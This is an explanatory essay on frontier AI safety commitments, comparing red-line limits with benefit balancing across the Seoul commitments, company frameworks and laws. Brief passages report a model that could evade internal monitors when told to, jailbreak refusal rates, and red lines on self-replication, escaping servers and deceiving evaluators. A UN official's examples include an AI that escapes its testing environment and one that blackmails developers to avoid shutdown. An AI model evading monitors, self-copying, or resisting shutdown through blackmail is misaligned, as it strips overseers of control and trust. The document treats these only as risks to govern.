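# Red lines and benefit balancing in frontier AI safety commitments

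## Two rules for deciding whether a dangerous AI model may go ahead

Frontier AI safety commitments are promises by AI companies about what they will do if one of their models could cause severe harm, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon. Each company describes how it will test for such dangers, what protections it will add, and when it will hold a model back. Companies have made two kinds of promise about holding models back. The first is not to develop or deploy a model whose risk passes an intolerable level, whatever good the model might do. The second allows the company to go ahead if the model's benefits justify its risks. Both often lead to the same decision. When they don't, a company following the first gives up a very useful model, while a company following the second knowingly accepts a chance of catastrophe.

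"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the models it covers change. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gave GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra as examples, but newer models have since overtaken all three.

A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it assesses severe risks from its models and decides whether to proceed. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September as its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Twelve companies had a framework by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of these frameworks had conditions for halting deployment, and eight had them for halting development.

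In this field, risk usually means the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. Residual risk is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. A model may contain detailed knowledge of dangerous pathogens and still pose little residual risk if it reliably refuses to share that knowledge and nobody can steal a copy.

Companies rarely estimate risk directly and mostly rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger required safeguards. In the version of OpenAI's framework that METR quoted, a model reaches the "High" biological threshold if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI then withholds the model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Ability is only a stand-in for risk, which also depends on how many people want to misuse the model and how well prepared society is, but testers can measure ability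 far more easily. Koessler and her co-authors therefore recommend that companies first decide how much risk is too much, then work out which abilities would make a model that risky, and base day-to-day decisions on those abilities.

### What the Seoul commitments contain

The best-known promise to stop is in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024. Sixteen organisations signed at the start. Nine were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, xAI and Inflection AI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. Nvidia, Magic and two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.ai, joined in February 2025, according to the regulatory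 news service MLex (2025), bringing the total to twenty. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025, but not all of them met the deadline.

The core of the commitments is in paragraphs II to IV, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces in full. Under paragraph II, each company sets thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and monitors how close its models come to them. The companies choose these thresholds themselves, and no outside body has to approve them. Companies should, however, take input from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate", explain their choice and give examples of intolerable situations. A threshold does not have to be a number. A company may define it by model capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards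 or the setting of deployment, provided that someone can assess whether it has been breached.

The text does not define "severe". One day later, 27 countries and the European Union agreed to develop shared risk thresholds. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024) gives their two leading examples: models that help non-state groups to obtain or use chemical or biological weapons, and models that evade human oversight. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) covers a much wider range of risks that could become intolerable, including large-scale discrimination, economic loss and unwelcome changes to social norms. A signatory could adopt either view and still comply with paragraph II.

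Under paragraph III, companies explain how they will keep risks within the thresholds, for example by changing how a model behaves or protecting the weights of unreleased models (the numerical parameters a thief would need to run a copy).

Paragraph IV sets out the stopping rule. If a model's risks "meet or exceed" the thresholds, the company follows a process fixed in advance, and it develops or deploys the model further only if it assesses that residual risk would stay below the thresholds. "In the extreme", companies commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation can bring the risk below the thresholds.

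That sentence covers development as well as release, although Michelle Donelan, then the UK's technology secretary, described the thresholds as points beyond which companies "won't release their models". It applies only when safeguards fail, so the halt can end. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, read it that way in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), welcoming the promise to halt dangerous models "until they can make them safe". The company itself judges whether its safeguards are good enough. The wording also leaves open whether an available but extremely expensive safeguard counts as one that "cannot be applied".

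The preamble loosens all of this somewhat. It says that companies' approaches "may evolve in the future" because the science is still developing, and that a company that changes its approach will publish the change and its reasons. So a threshold binds a company for as long as the current version of its framework stands. Frameworks can change often. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's RSP since September 2023, four of them dated between February and May 2026.

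The stopping rule in paragraph IV is based only on the risk, the mitigations and the threshold, not on the model's benefits. The phrase "societal benefit" appears in paragraph VII, but that paragraph covers how much a company must disclose to the public. In the preamble, the companies also promise to build systems that help with "the world's greatest challenges", but this does not change the stopping rule. Beth Barnes, the head of METR, accordingly welcomed the commitments as an agreement to set "red lines". In the same press release, Tino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, instead hoped that such efforts would help countries to strike "a sensible balance between innovation and safety". That may be a fair hope for policy as a whole, but the stopping rule the companies signed does not include such a balance.

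Companies have since made other voluntary pledges with a different emphasis. In September 2026, six companies signed a White House commitment centred on independent audits and internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). In December, several agreed to ten broad principles for "human-centred" AI (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*).

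### The rules stated formally

Let *r* be a model's residual risk, measured here as the chance per year that it causes a catastrophe of a stated size. Let *t* be a limit that someone has fixed beforehand. A red line is then the rule:

**Proceed only if *r* ≤ *t*.**

(The Seoul wording is slightly stricter because residual risk must stay below the threshold, but estimates of AI risk are too rough for the difference to matter.) The rule does not include the model's benefit, so no increase in benefit can change the answer. The rule also permits a company to go ahead without requiring it to, so the company may still decide against a model under the limit for any other reason.

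Benefit balancing, which people also call a compensatory rule, needs two more quantities. Let *B* be the expected benefit of going ahead and *H* the expected harm, which is each possible harm multiplied by its probability and then added up. In its simple form the rule is:

**Proceed if *B* > *H*.**

Under the comparative form, the company calculates *B* − *H* for every option it has, such as releasing now, releasing to fewer users, waiting for better safeguards or dropping the model, and takes the option with the highest result. This form is more demanding because a release may do more good than harm and still be worse than the same release six months later.

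Under the balancing rule in Google's 2018 AI principles, where there was a material risk of harm, Google would proceed only if it believed that the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks". This can be written as *B* > *kH*, where *k* is a number above 1 that Google did not specify. Koessler and her co-authors call this a risk threshold, "albeit a very vague one". It is not a red line as defined here, because a large enough benefit would allow Google to proceed at any level of risk.

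A limit also needs a unit. Aviation regulators set theirs per flight-hour and nuclear regulators per reactor-year. A limit per model can allow more total risk than the same limit per company, because ten models that each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe together have a chance of nearly 1 in 1,000. The company must also decide whether *r* is the model's absolute risk, meaning all the risk it poses regardless of what other developers do, or its marginal risk, meaning only what it adds to existing risk.

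The people who set a red line can still take benefits into account. Standard risk management separates the choice of a limit from its use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a sequence in which an organisation first sets its criteria for acceptable risk, then identifies and analyses the risks, and only then compares the results with the criteria. Benefits can inform the criteria in the first step. US nuclear regulators compared nuclear power with coal when they considered how much risk was acceptable. Maritime regulators took a figure from aviation for how much benefit society should get for each expected death and applied it to shipping. Koessler and her co-authors say that a regulator can set a less strict limit where an activity promises more good.

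The result is a red line because nobody reopens the question when a particular model comes up for decision. But while risk estimates remain unreliable, Koessler and her co-authors want thresholds to inform decisions without settling them. They accept that a company might keep a lenient capability threshold because the capabilities bring large benefits. A limit used this way is one consideration among several, whatever the company's framework calls it.

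### An example with numbers

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company's limit is a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a catastrophe that kills 10 million people. A model at that limit causes 1,000 expected deaths a year (10 million divided by 10,000). The company has a model that would save 5,000 lives a year through better medicine, and its best estimate of the model's residual risk is 3 in 10,000.

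The expected harm is 3,000 deaths a year. The red line forbids the model because a probability of 3 in 10,000 is above the limit, but simple balancing allows it because the 5,000 lives saved exceed the 3,000 expected deaths. If the probability were ten times higher, at 30 in 10,000, expected deaths would rise to 30,000 and balancing would forbid the model as well.

In another case, the company adds safeguards that cut the risk to 0.5 in 10,000 but make the model less useful, so it saves 4,000 lives. In a further case, a model with the same low risk does very little good.

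| Yearly chance of catastrophe | Expected deaths a year | Lives saved a year | Red line | Simple balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 in 10,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 | Forbids | Allows |
| 30 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 5,000 | Forbids | Forbids |
| 0.5 in 10,000 | 500 | 4,000 | Permits | Allows |
| 0.5 in 10,000 | 500 | 100 | Permits | Forbids |

The safeguarded model has a net gain of 3,500 lives, compared with 2,000 for the original. If the company can build the safeguarded model, comparative balancing rejects the original, as the red line does. Balancing is stricter than the red line in the last row. It rejects a nearly useless model that is expected to kill more people than it saves, while a red line allows such a model as long as its risk is under the limit.

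For a model that saves 5,000 lives, expected deaths equal lives saved at a risk of 5 in 10,000. The red line, set at 1 in 10,000, and simple balancing therefore disagree about that model only when its risk lies between 1 and 5 in 10,000. This range widens as the benefit grows, and it disappears for a model that saves 1,000 lives, because the break-even risk then equals the limit. Someone who expected a typical model to save about 1,000 lives a year could have arrived at this limit by balancing. If a later model would save five times as many, a company that balances would recalculate and accept more risk, while a company with a red line would keep its limit, although it may later argue for a new one that applies to every model.

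Balancing also doesn't require a company to weigh lost and saved lives equally. A company might count each death in a catastrophe twice because it thinks a disaster on that scale does further damage to society. In the original case, the weighted harm would then be 6,000, and the company would hold the model back. It would still be balancing, because it would let the model go ahead if it saved 7,000 lives.

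### Limiting one's own risk and minimising everyone's

People who refuse to trade catastrophe against benefits may have either of two rules in mind. The first is a red line like those in the Seoul commitments, which limits the risk that a developer's own model creates. The second is lexical priority, which picks the option with the lowest *P*, the total probability of catastrophe from all sources if the company takes that option, and considers other benefits only to break ties. (The name comes from dictionaries, where the second letter of a word matters only if the first letters match.) Unlike a red line, lexical priority sets no limit *t*.

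The two rules can conflict. Suppose other developers' models pose a 20 in 10,000 yearly chance of catastrophe. The company's own model would add 3 in 10,000, but it would also find and repair weaknesses that attackers could exploit, lowering the risk from other developers' models to 12 in 10,000. Lexical priority would require the company to go ahead because the total risk falls from 20 to about 15 in 10,000, but a limit of 1 in 10,000 on the risk added by its own model would forbid it.

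If the safeguarded model in the table, which has a risk of 0.5 in 10,000 and saves 4,000 lives, did nothing to reduce other risks, the limit would permit it. Lexical priority would forbid it, because the total chance of catastrophe is slightly lower without the model and the 4,000 lives would count only if the chances were equal. Few people would accept that result, and it is the source of the main objections to lexical priority. Those objections do not automatically apply to a limit, because a limit allows small risks.

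Paragraph IV of the Seoul commitments is a limit of this kind. It covers the risks that a company's own "model or system" poses and does not commit companies to minimising the world's total risk. A signatory might expect its dangerous model to make the world safer overall, perhaps because a less careful rival would otherwise lead. It could then argue for going ahead on the basis of lexical priority or balancing, but Paragraph IV contains no exception for such a case.

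## What current company frameworks and laws say about benefits

Anthropic and OpenAI, which both signed the Seoul commitments, have since allowed for such cases in their frameworks. Anthropic has moved further towards balancing. It now aims for its models' benefits to outweigh their harms, and it promises to delay a model only in certain competitive situations. OpenAI does not consider benefits in its test and still promises to halt at a fixed level of capability, but it may relax its safeguards if a rival builds a dangerous model without comparable ones.

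### Anthropic's risk-benefit determination

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on 8 July. In the introduction, Anthropic writes that it aims "to make sure that the benefits of our models exceed their costs" for the world at large. In the notation used earlier, this is *B* > *H*, the simple form of balancing. Anthropic adds no margin like the one in Google's 2018 principles, and it doesn't commit to comparing a release with waiting or with releasing to fewer users. This is only an aim, and nothing in the policy obliges Anthropic to withhold a model that fails to meet it.

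Anthropic weighs benefits against risks in its Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. They cover all its publicly deployed models and some that it uses only internally. Under section 3.3, Anthropic analyses the absolute risk that remains from each kind of threat after safeguards, then assesses the overall risk. It then makes a "risk-benefit determination", explaining "whether, and if so why," it believes that benefits justify the risks. The policy doesn't specify which benefits count, how to measure them, how far they must exceed the risks, or what level of risk no benefit could justify. Outsiders can therefore check that Anthropic has given its reasons, but the policy provides no standard for judging them.

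Risk Reports don't accompany each release. When Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it must publish an analysis of the new model's risks, but the policy doesn't require a new risk-benefit determination at that point. Anthropic could therefore sell a model for several months before explaining in public why its benefits justify its risks.

Anthropic has to do more if it relies on marginal risk. This applies when it finds that AI systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry, and it justifies going ahead partly because other developers' models would pose risks anyway. It must then:

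- compare its models' abilities and safeguards with those of competitors;
- explain how the comparison affected its risk assessment;
- analyse the benefits of keeping its existing models or advancing the frontier;
- describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation.

The benefits in this extra analysis can include Anthropic's mission and "our ability to contribute to AI safety research and policy development". Unlike the medical advances in the earlier example, these benefits come from Anthropic's position as a leading developer. Almost any frontier model helps to maintain that position, so the same benefit could count in favour of almost every release. But the benefit may be real. If Anthropic's research makes other companies' models safer, it lowers the total chance of catastrophe, and even someone who gives lexical priority to lowering that chance would have to count it.

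Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the marginal risk is small. A competitor's reckless behavior may therefore help justify a release, but Anthropic shouldn't use it to call a dangerous model safe.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, normally make the final decision. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the company's directors. If marginal risk plays "a major role" in the decision, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report. Decisions that depend heavily on benefits have no similar requirement. If Anthropic judged that a model's absolute risk was high but its benefits were greater, and made no comparison with rivals, the two executives could approve it by themselves.

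Outside experts have a smaller role. Anthropic must obtain an external review when a Risk Report covers "highly capable" models and the public version omits information that a safety researcher would consider important. The Trust can also request a review. Reviewers may publish their disagreements with Anthropic's reasoning, but they can't block a release.

### What Anthropic still promises unconditionally

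Anthropic separates what it expects to do "regardless of what any other company does" from its recommendations for the whole industry. Its own plans include publishing Risk Reports and a roadmap of safety goals, and protecting employees who report breaches. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, it also promises to keep protections at least as strong as its current ones, which include filters that detect dangerous requests, restricted access for trusted users and measures against theft of the model's weights.

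The industry recommendations are closer to the thresholds in the Seoul commitments. Under the recommendations, a developer should make a "strong argument" at each capability level that its models won't make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. Anthropic writes of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic's recommendations for the industry exceed its own commitments most clearly for models that could replace the few specialists able to design new biological or chemical weapons. It recommends that developers of such models have protections that even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to defeat, which would probably mean meeting SL4, a demanding security standard from the think tank RAND. Anthropic itself promises protections at least as strong as those it already has for known weapons, covering more uses, and policy recommendations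 for detecting and responding to such threats. It may do more than this, but if it built such a model and did only what it had promised, it would fall short of what it believes the situation requires.

Anthropic promises to delay models in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model. It defines such a model as one that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or one that appears when automated research has doubled the pace of AI progress.

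If Anthropic has such a model or is about to develop one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

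Neither promise depends on benefits. Each works much like a red line while its conditions hold. But neither applies if a careless competitor is close behind, which is when the pressure to continue would probably be strongest. Uncertainty also weakens them, because they depend on clear or strong evidence, and Anthropic expects to often lack enough information about its rivals. In other situations, it "would strongly consider pausing", which leaves it free to continue.

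Anthropic dropped a broader commitment in February 2026, arguing that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Unlike paragraph IV of the Seoul commitments, the current policy has no level of risk at which Anthropic promises to stop regardless of what its rivals do.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

The latest published version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025) covers severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic's policy covers still larger disasters, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems, so the two companies' rules don't cover exactly the same risks.

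OpenAI tracks three areas of capability and sets two thresholds in each. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases an existing danger and "Critical" if it creates a new kind of danger.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention |
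| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting important weaknesses | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or carries out new kinds of attack when given only a goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, or sustains progress at about five times the 2024 speed |

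Under its guidelines, OpenAI can't release a model that reaches High in biology or cybersecurity until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It must also protect the model against theft during development. For a model that reaches High in self-improvement, the guidelines require only the protection against theft.

At the Critical level, OpenAI must also "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard, and those safeguards must sufficiently minimise the risk while work continues. This is close to paragraph IV of the Seoul commitments, because the company stops until it can make the model safe. OpenAI itself decides what the Critical standard is and whether it has met it.

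Benefits are not part of this test. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel, considers the model's capabilities, the ways it could cause severe harm, the effectiveness of the safeguards and the baseline risk from other companies' models. It has to choose measures that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still mitigating the risk. A very useful model might therefore get a less disruptive safeguard, but its usefulness can't make up for a missing one. The group only makes recommendations, which OpenAI's leadership can reject. A board committee oversees the decisions.

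Much depends on what "sufficiently" means, and OpenAI gives no number. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of version 2, points out that the sections on safeguards generally don't state how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work. It concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". That is too harsh on the halt at Critical, which gives OpenAI something definite to do, but it is a fairer criticism of the test for ending the halt.

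GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach the Critical level, which it did in cybersecurity. On 1 September, OpenAI judged in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk for release. It released the model two days later, announcing the release in its *Safety overview* (2026). At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work. OpenAI wanted defenders to have the model, but it justified the release by its safeguards and did not argue that the benefits outweighed the remaining danger.

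OpenAI considered Astra's safeguards sufficient overall, but a more cautious company could have applied the same rule to the same results and held the model back. In one set of tests designed to get around its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Additional filters and monitoring are meant to catch what the model doesn't refuse, but Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers told it to try.

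OpenAI wrote in version 2 of its framework that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. On 7 August, it decided that Astra might have reached that level. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the update as a future step. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed tougher evidence requirements. It argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards. OpenAI was working on a framework to codify such practices.

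### OpenAI's adjustment clause

Section 4.3 of the OpenAI framework covers the careless rival. If another developer builds or releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires in that area. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It may then make the change only if it

- judges that the change won't "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm";
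- publicly acknowledges the change;
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

This escape clause changes how OpenAI measures risk, but it doesn't weigh risk against benefits. It gives no more leeway to a model that could cure a disease than to one that writes advertisements. OpenAI normally asks whether its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk from its own deployment, although it takes the baseline risk from other models into account. Under the clause, it mainly asks how much a change would add to the risk that the world already faces.

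Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a rival's poorly protected model creates a 20 in 10,000 yearly chance of catastrophe. OpenAI's model would add 0.5 in 10,000 with its usual safeguards and 3 in 10,000 with weaker ones. Relaxing the safeguards would raise the total risk from 20.5 to 23 in 10,000, or by about 12%. OpenAI doesn't explain whether that increase is "meaningful". If people who would misuse OpenAI's model could do the same damage with the rival's, the real increase might be close to zero and the condition easy to meet. A limit of 1 in 10,000 on the model's absolute risk would rule out the weaker safeguards in both cases.

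A rival can't, however, change the biological capability threshold. OpenAI defines High biological capability by comparison with the tools available in 2021, so a model remains High even if similar models become common. For new biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic similarly compares its models with a world that has only the best AI of 2023. These fixed comparisons prevent each new release from making the next one seem less dangerous. OpenAI's clause instead changes the safeguards that the threshold requires. It could also shorten a halt at Critical, because a lower standard is easier to meet.

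### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 on 17 April. *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, a summary by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, says the framework's main rule is that no model can be broadly deployed until an internal governance body has approved a documented safety case. A safety case is a structured argument that the model is safe enough. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary, welcomes the update overall but criticises its reliance on internal judgement "with limited external accountability".

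Google DeepMind describes its framework as enabling innovation and deployment "consistent with our AI Principles", which are set out in a separate document. Google rewrote those principles in February 2025 but kept the idea that a model's likely benefits should substantially outweigh its foreseeable risks. If Google applies both documents, a model needs to meet this benefit test and also have an adequate safety case, so benefits could not replace the safety case.

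Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI set out their rules in frameworks that they published in 2025 and may since have revised. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* had the strongest language about stopping. Meta would stop developing a model that would uniquely enable a catastrophic scenario if it couldn't mitigate the risk, and it would not release a model that gave significant help towards one. Meta also wrote there that it considers benefits as well as risks when it decides how to develop and release advanced AI, but it didn't clearly explain how this fits with those limits. The most natural reading is that benefits matter only below the stopping point, but the statement about benefits doesn't include that restriction.

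Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* committed the company to pausing both development and deployment if it found a risk it could not sufficiently mitigate. The pause would last until mitigation methods could address the risk. The framework made no exception for cases where a model was very useful or rivals were careless. When assessing risk, however, Microsoft considered what a model would add to the tools and information already available, so other companies' releases could still affect the result.

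Amazon promised not to deploy models that exceeded its thresholds without appropriate safeguards, which is weaker than a promise to stop development. xAI used test scores as its conditions for deployment. Its models had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry, and to lie less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models stay honest under pressure. These limits are easy to check, but a model could meet both while its actual chance of contributing to a catastrophe remained unknown.

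| Company and version | When it promises to hold back | How benefits or rivals can affect the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 3.4 (July 2026) | Delays "highly capable" models if it has a clear lead, or if all rivals with such models are safe and it doesn't yet match them | Weighs benefits in every Risk Report; may also rely on marginal risk |
| OpenAI, 2 (April 2025) | No release at High and no further development at Critical without sufficient safeguards | No weighing of benefits; may lower safeguards if a rival's are worse |
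| Google DeepMind, 3.1 (April 2026) | No broad deployment without an approved safety case | Benefits count through Google's AI Principles |
| Meta (2025) | Stops development if it can't mitigate a unique catastrophic risk; doesn't release models that give significant help | Considers benefits and risks together in its general approach |
| Microsoft (2025) | Pauses development and deployment if it can't sufficiently mitigate a risk | Considers what the model adds to existing tools |
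| Amazon (2025) | No deployment above its thresholds without appropriate safeguards | No exception in the promise itself |
| xAI (2025) | No deployment if test scores exceed fixed limits | No exception in the score limits |

### What the law requires

Regulators have mostly let companies decide how much risk is acceptable. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act, comes closest to a stopping rule. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to proceed with a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable, but they write the criteria themselves. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template based mainly on that chapter, includes risk acceptance as an assessment step. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework that covers their thresholds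 and safeguards. The law sets no limit on risk, so a company could comply with a balancing rule as long as it published and followed that rule. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act with a ban on releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The version Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated is closer to California's transparency law and is due to take effect in January 2027. OpenAI handles such requirements in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and continues to use the Preparedness Framework for its own approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond the law.

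### How many companies refuse trade-offs

Of the seven companies, only Microsoft promised to halt both development and deployment without allowing for benefits or making an exception for rivals, though its promise depended on a risk assessment that took existing tools into account. Meta's stopping rule also covered both, but Meta gave benefits a general role. The clauses from Amazon and xAI had no exceptions but covered only deployment. OpenAI's halt covers development too, subject to the adjustment clause.

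Anthropic joined this count recently. METR's December 2025 comparison still used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which committed the company to reducing its models' absolute risk to acceptable levels regardless of what other developers did.

Three of the seven companies give benefits an explicit role: Anthropic in its Risk Reports, Meta in its general approach and Google through its principles. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft let existing risks or tools affect their assessments. A company that does this can permit a model that an absolute limit would forbid, even if nobody mentions the model's benefits.

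Companies could also consider benefits when they set their thresholds, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI describes doing so. OpenAI's five criteria for tracking an ability all concern the harm it could cause, which must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

General risk management standards similarly differ on whether to consider benefits. Ziosi and colleagues explain that the international standard ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, which includes opportunities as well as losses. ISO/IEC Guide 51, a safety guide, covers only the probability and severity of harm. Anthropic's risk-benefit determination is closer to ISO 31000, and OpenAI's safeguard test is closer to Guide 51. Ziosi and colleagues give priority to Guide 51 for frontier AI because they believe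 protecting human life comes first in that field.

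## The case for limits that no benefit can buy

Most of these company rules allow for benefits, a rival's conduct or the company's own judgement. Supporters of red lines want rules on the worst risks to allow for none of these. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign that began at the United Nations in September 2025, defines red lines as prohibitions on things too dangerous to permit "under any circumstances". Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, write in their recommendations for thresholds that intolerable risks "are absolute". In their view, no benefit could excuse failing to make every reasonable effort to avoid them.

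### Who wants red lines and what they would prohibit

More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed the Global Call. Some signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton, work at companies that it would restrict. The signatories want governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". They haven't agreed on a list of red lines, and the organisers offer only examples. Some of these restrict uses of AI, such as giving it the authority to launch nuclear weapons, while others restrict what an AI system may be able to do.

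Chinese and Western scientists had already agreed on a short list of red lines in Beijing in March 2024, at one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), and published it as the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Raman and colleagues cover more, with thresholds for eight kinds of risk.

| Area | IDAIS | Examples from the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* | Raman and colleagues |
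|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons of mass destruction | No AI that substantially increases anyone's ability to design them | No deployment of AI that helps to develop them | Model is substantially more useful to an attacker than existing sources |
| Cyberattacks | No AI able to carry out seriously harmful attacks by itself | No uncontrolled release of agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure | Model can help to create new or highly sophisticated attacks |
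| Self-replication | No AI able to copy or improve itself without human approval | The same, covering both development and deployment | Model can copy itself or escape from its developer's servers |
| Deception | No AI able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about the other red lines | No AI that deceives users into thinking it is human | Model can substantially and persistently deceive its evaluators |
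| Jobs | None | None | AI displaces so many workers, without measures such as a basic income, that large groups can't support themselves |

Raman and colleagues place the Berkeley thresholds well short of the red line, the intolerable outcome itself, because they consider both risk estimates and safeguards unreliable. If the red line is self-replication, for example, they want the threshold set several levels of ability earlier. For a model whose weights will be public, they suggest a threshold about halfway to the ability of a human expert. Crossing a threshold doesn't always mean a halt. Below the intolerable level, they want regulators to advise on how to weigh risks against benefits.

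Senior UN officials have taken up the idea. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, asked for international red lines on 7 September 2026 (Stanciuc, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026). His examples of AI that is "too powerful" were a system that escapes its testing environment and one that blackmails its developers to avoid being turned off. But governments are unlikely to meet the campaign's deadline. On 24 November, Secretary-General António Guterres was still urging them to agree on common baselines for frontier AI (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). He wanted a global framework within a year (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026).

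### Catastrophes that nobody can undo

People usually find out how much risk to accept by making mistakes. After a plane crash, regulators ground the aircraft, engineers look for the fault and the airline compensates the families. This works only if enough people survive with the power to act. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, who signed the Global Call, writes that with AI "we may not get a chance to learn from our mistakes". In *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, supporters of the campaign argue that fines and criminal penalties can't deter AI behaviour that leads to "irreversible loss of human control", presumably because nobody could impose them afterwards.

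The argument's premises are that some AI catastrophes would be permanent and that weighing costs against benefits works tolerably well only when people can correct their errors. If both are true, companies should act before any harm occurs and take more care than their best estimate of the risk would suggest. Releasing a model can also be irreversible because, as Raman and colleagues point out, a company can quickly withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but not one whose weights it has published.

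This is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't by itself justify a red line. A company that weighs harms against benefits could give permanent harm so much weight that human extinction would outweigh almost any benefit. The argument also applies to some catastrophes more than others. The world could recover from an attack that killed 10 million people, although nobody could compensate the dead. Withholding a model can also cause permanent harm, for example if a patient dies waiting for a cure the model would have found. Supporters of red lines can reply that a halt mostly postpones benefits, since the company may resume once its safeguards work. That reply is stronger if the halt lasts months rather than decades.

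### Who bears the risk and who decides

In the earlier example with invented numbers, a model saved 5,000 lives a year and caused 3,000 expected deaths. The people who would die in a catastrophe may not be those the new medicines would save, even though the total looks favourable. Some of those who would die may live in countries where few patients could afford the medicines. Raman and colleagues add that a rich country might be able to pay for infrastructure damage that would be catastrophic for a poorer one.

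Türk made a similar point in an open letter a week after the speech on red lines, arguing that a single company shouldn't get to choose "which risks the world must accept". Türk added that young adults will inherit the results of decisions they have no say in (quoted in Global Issues, *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’*, 2026).

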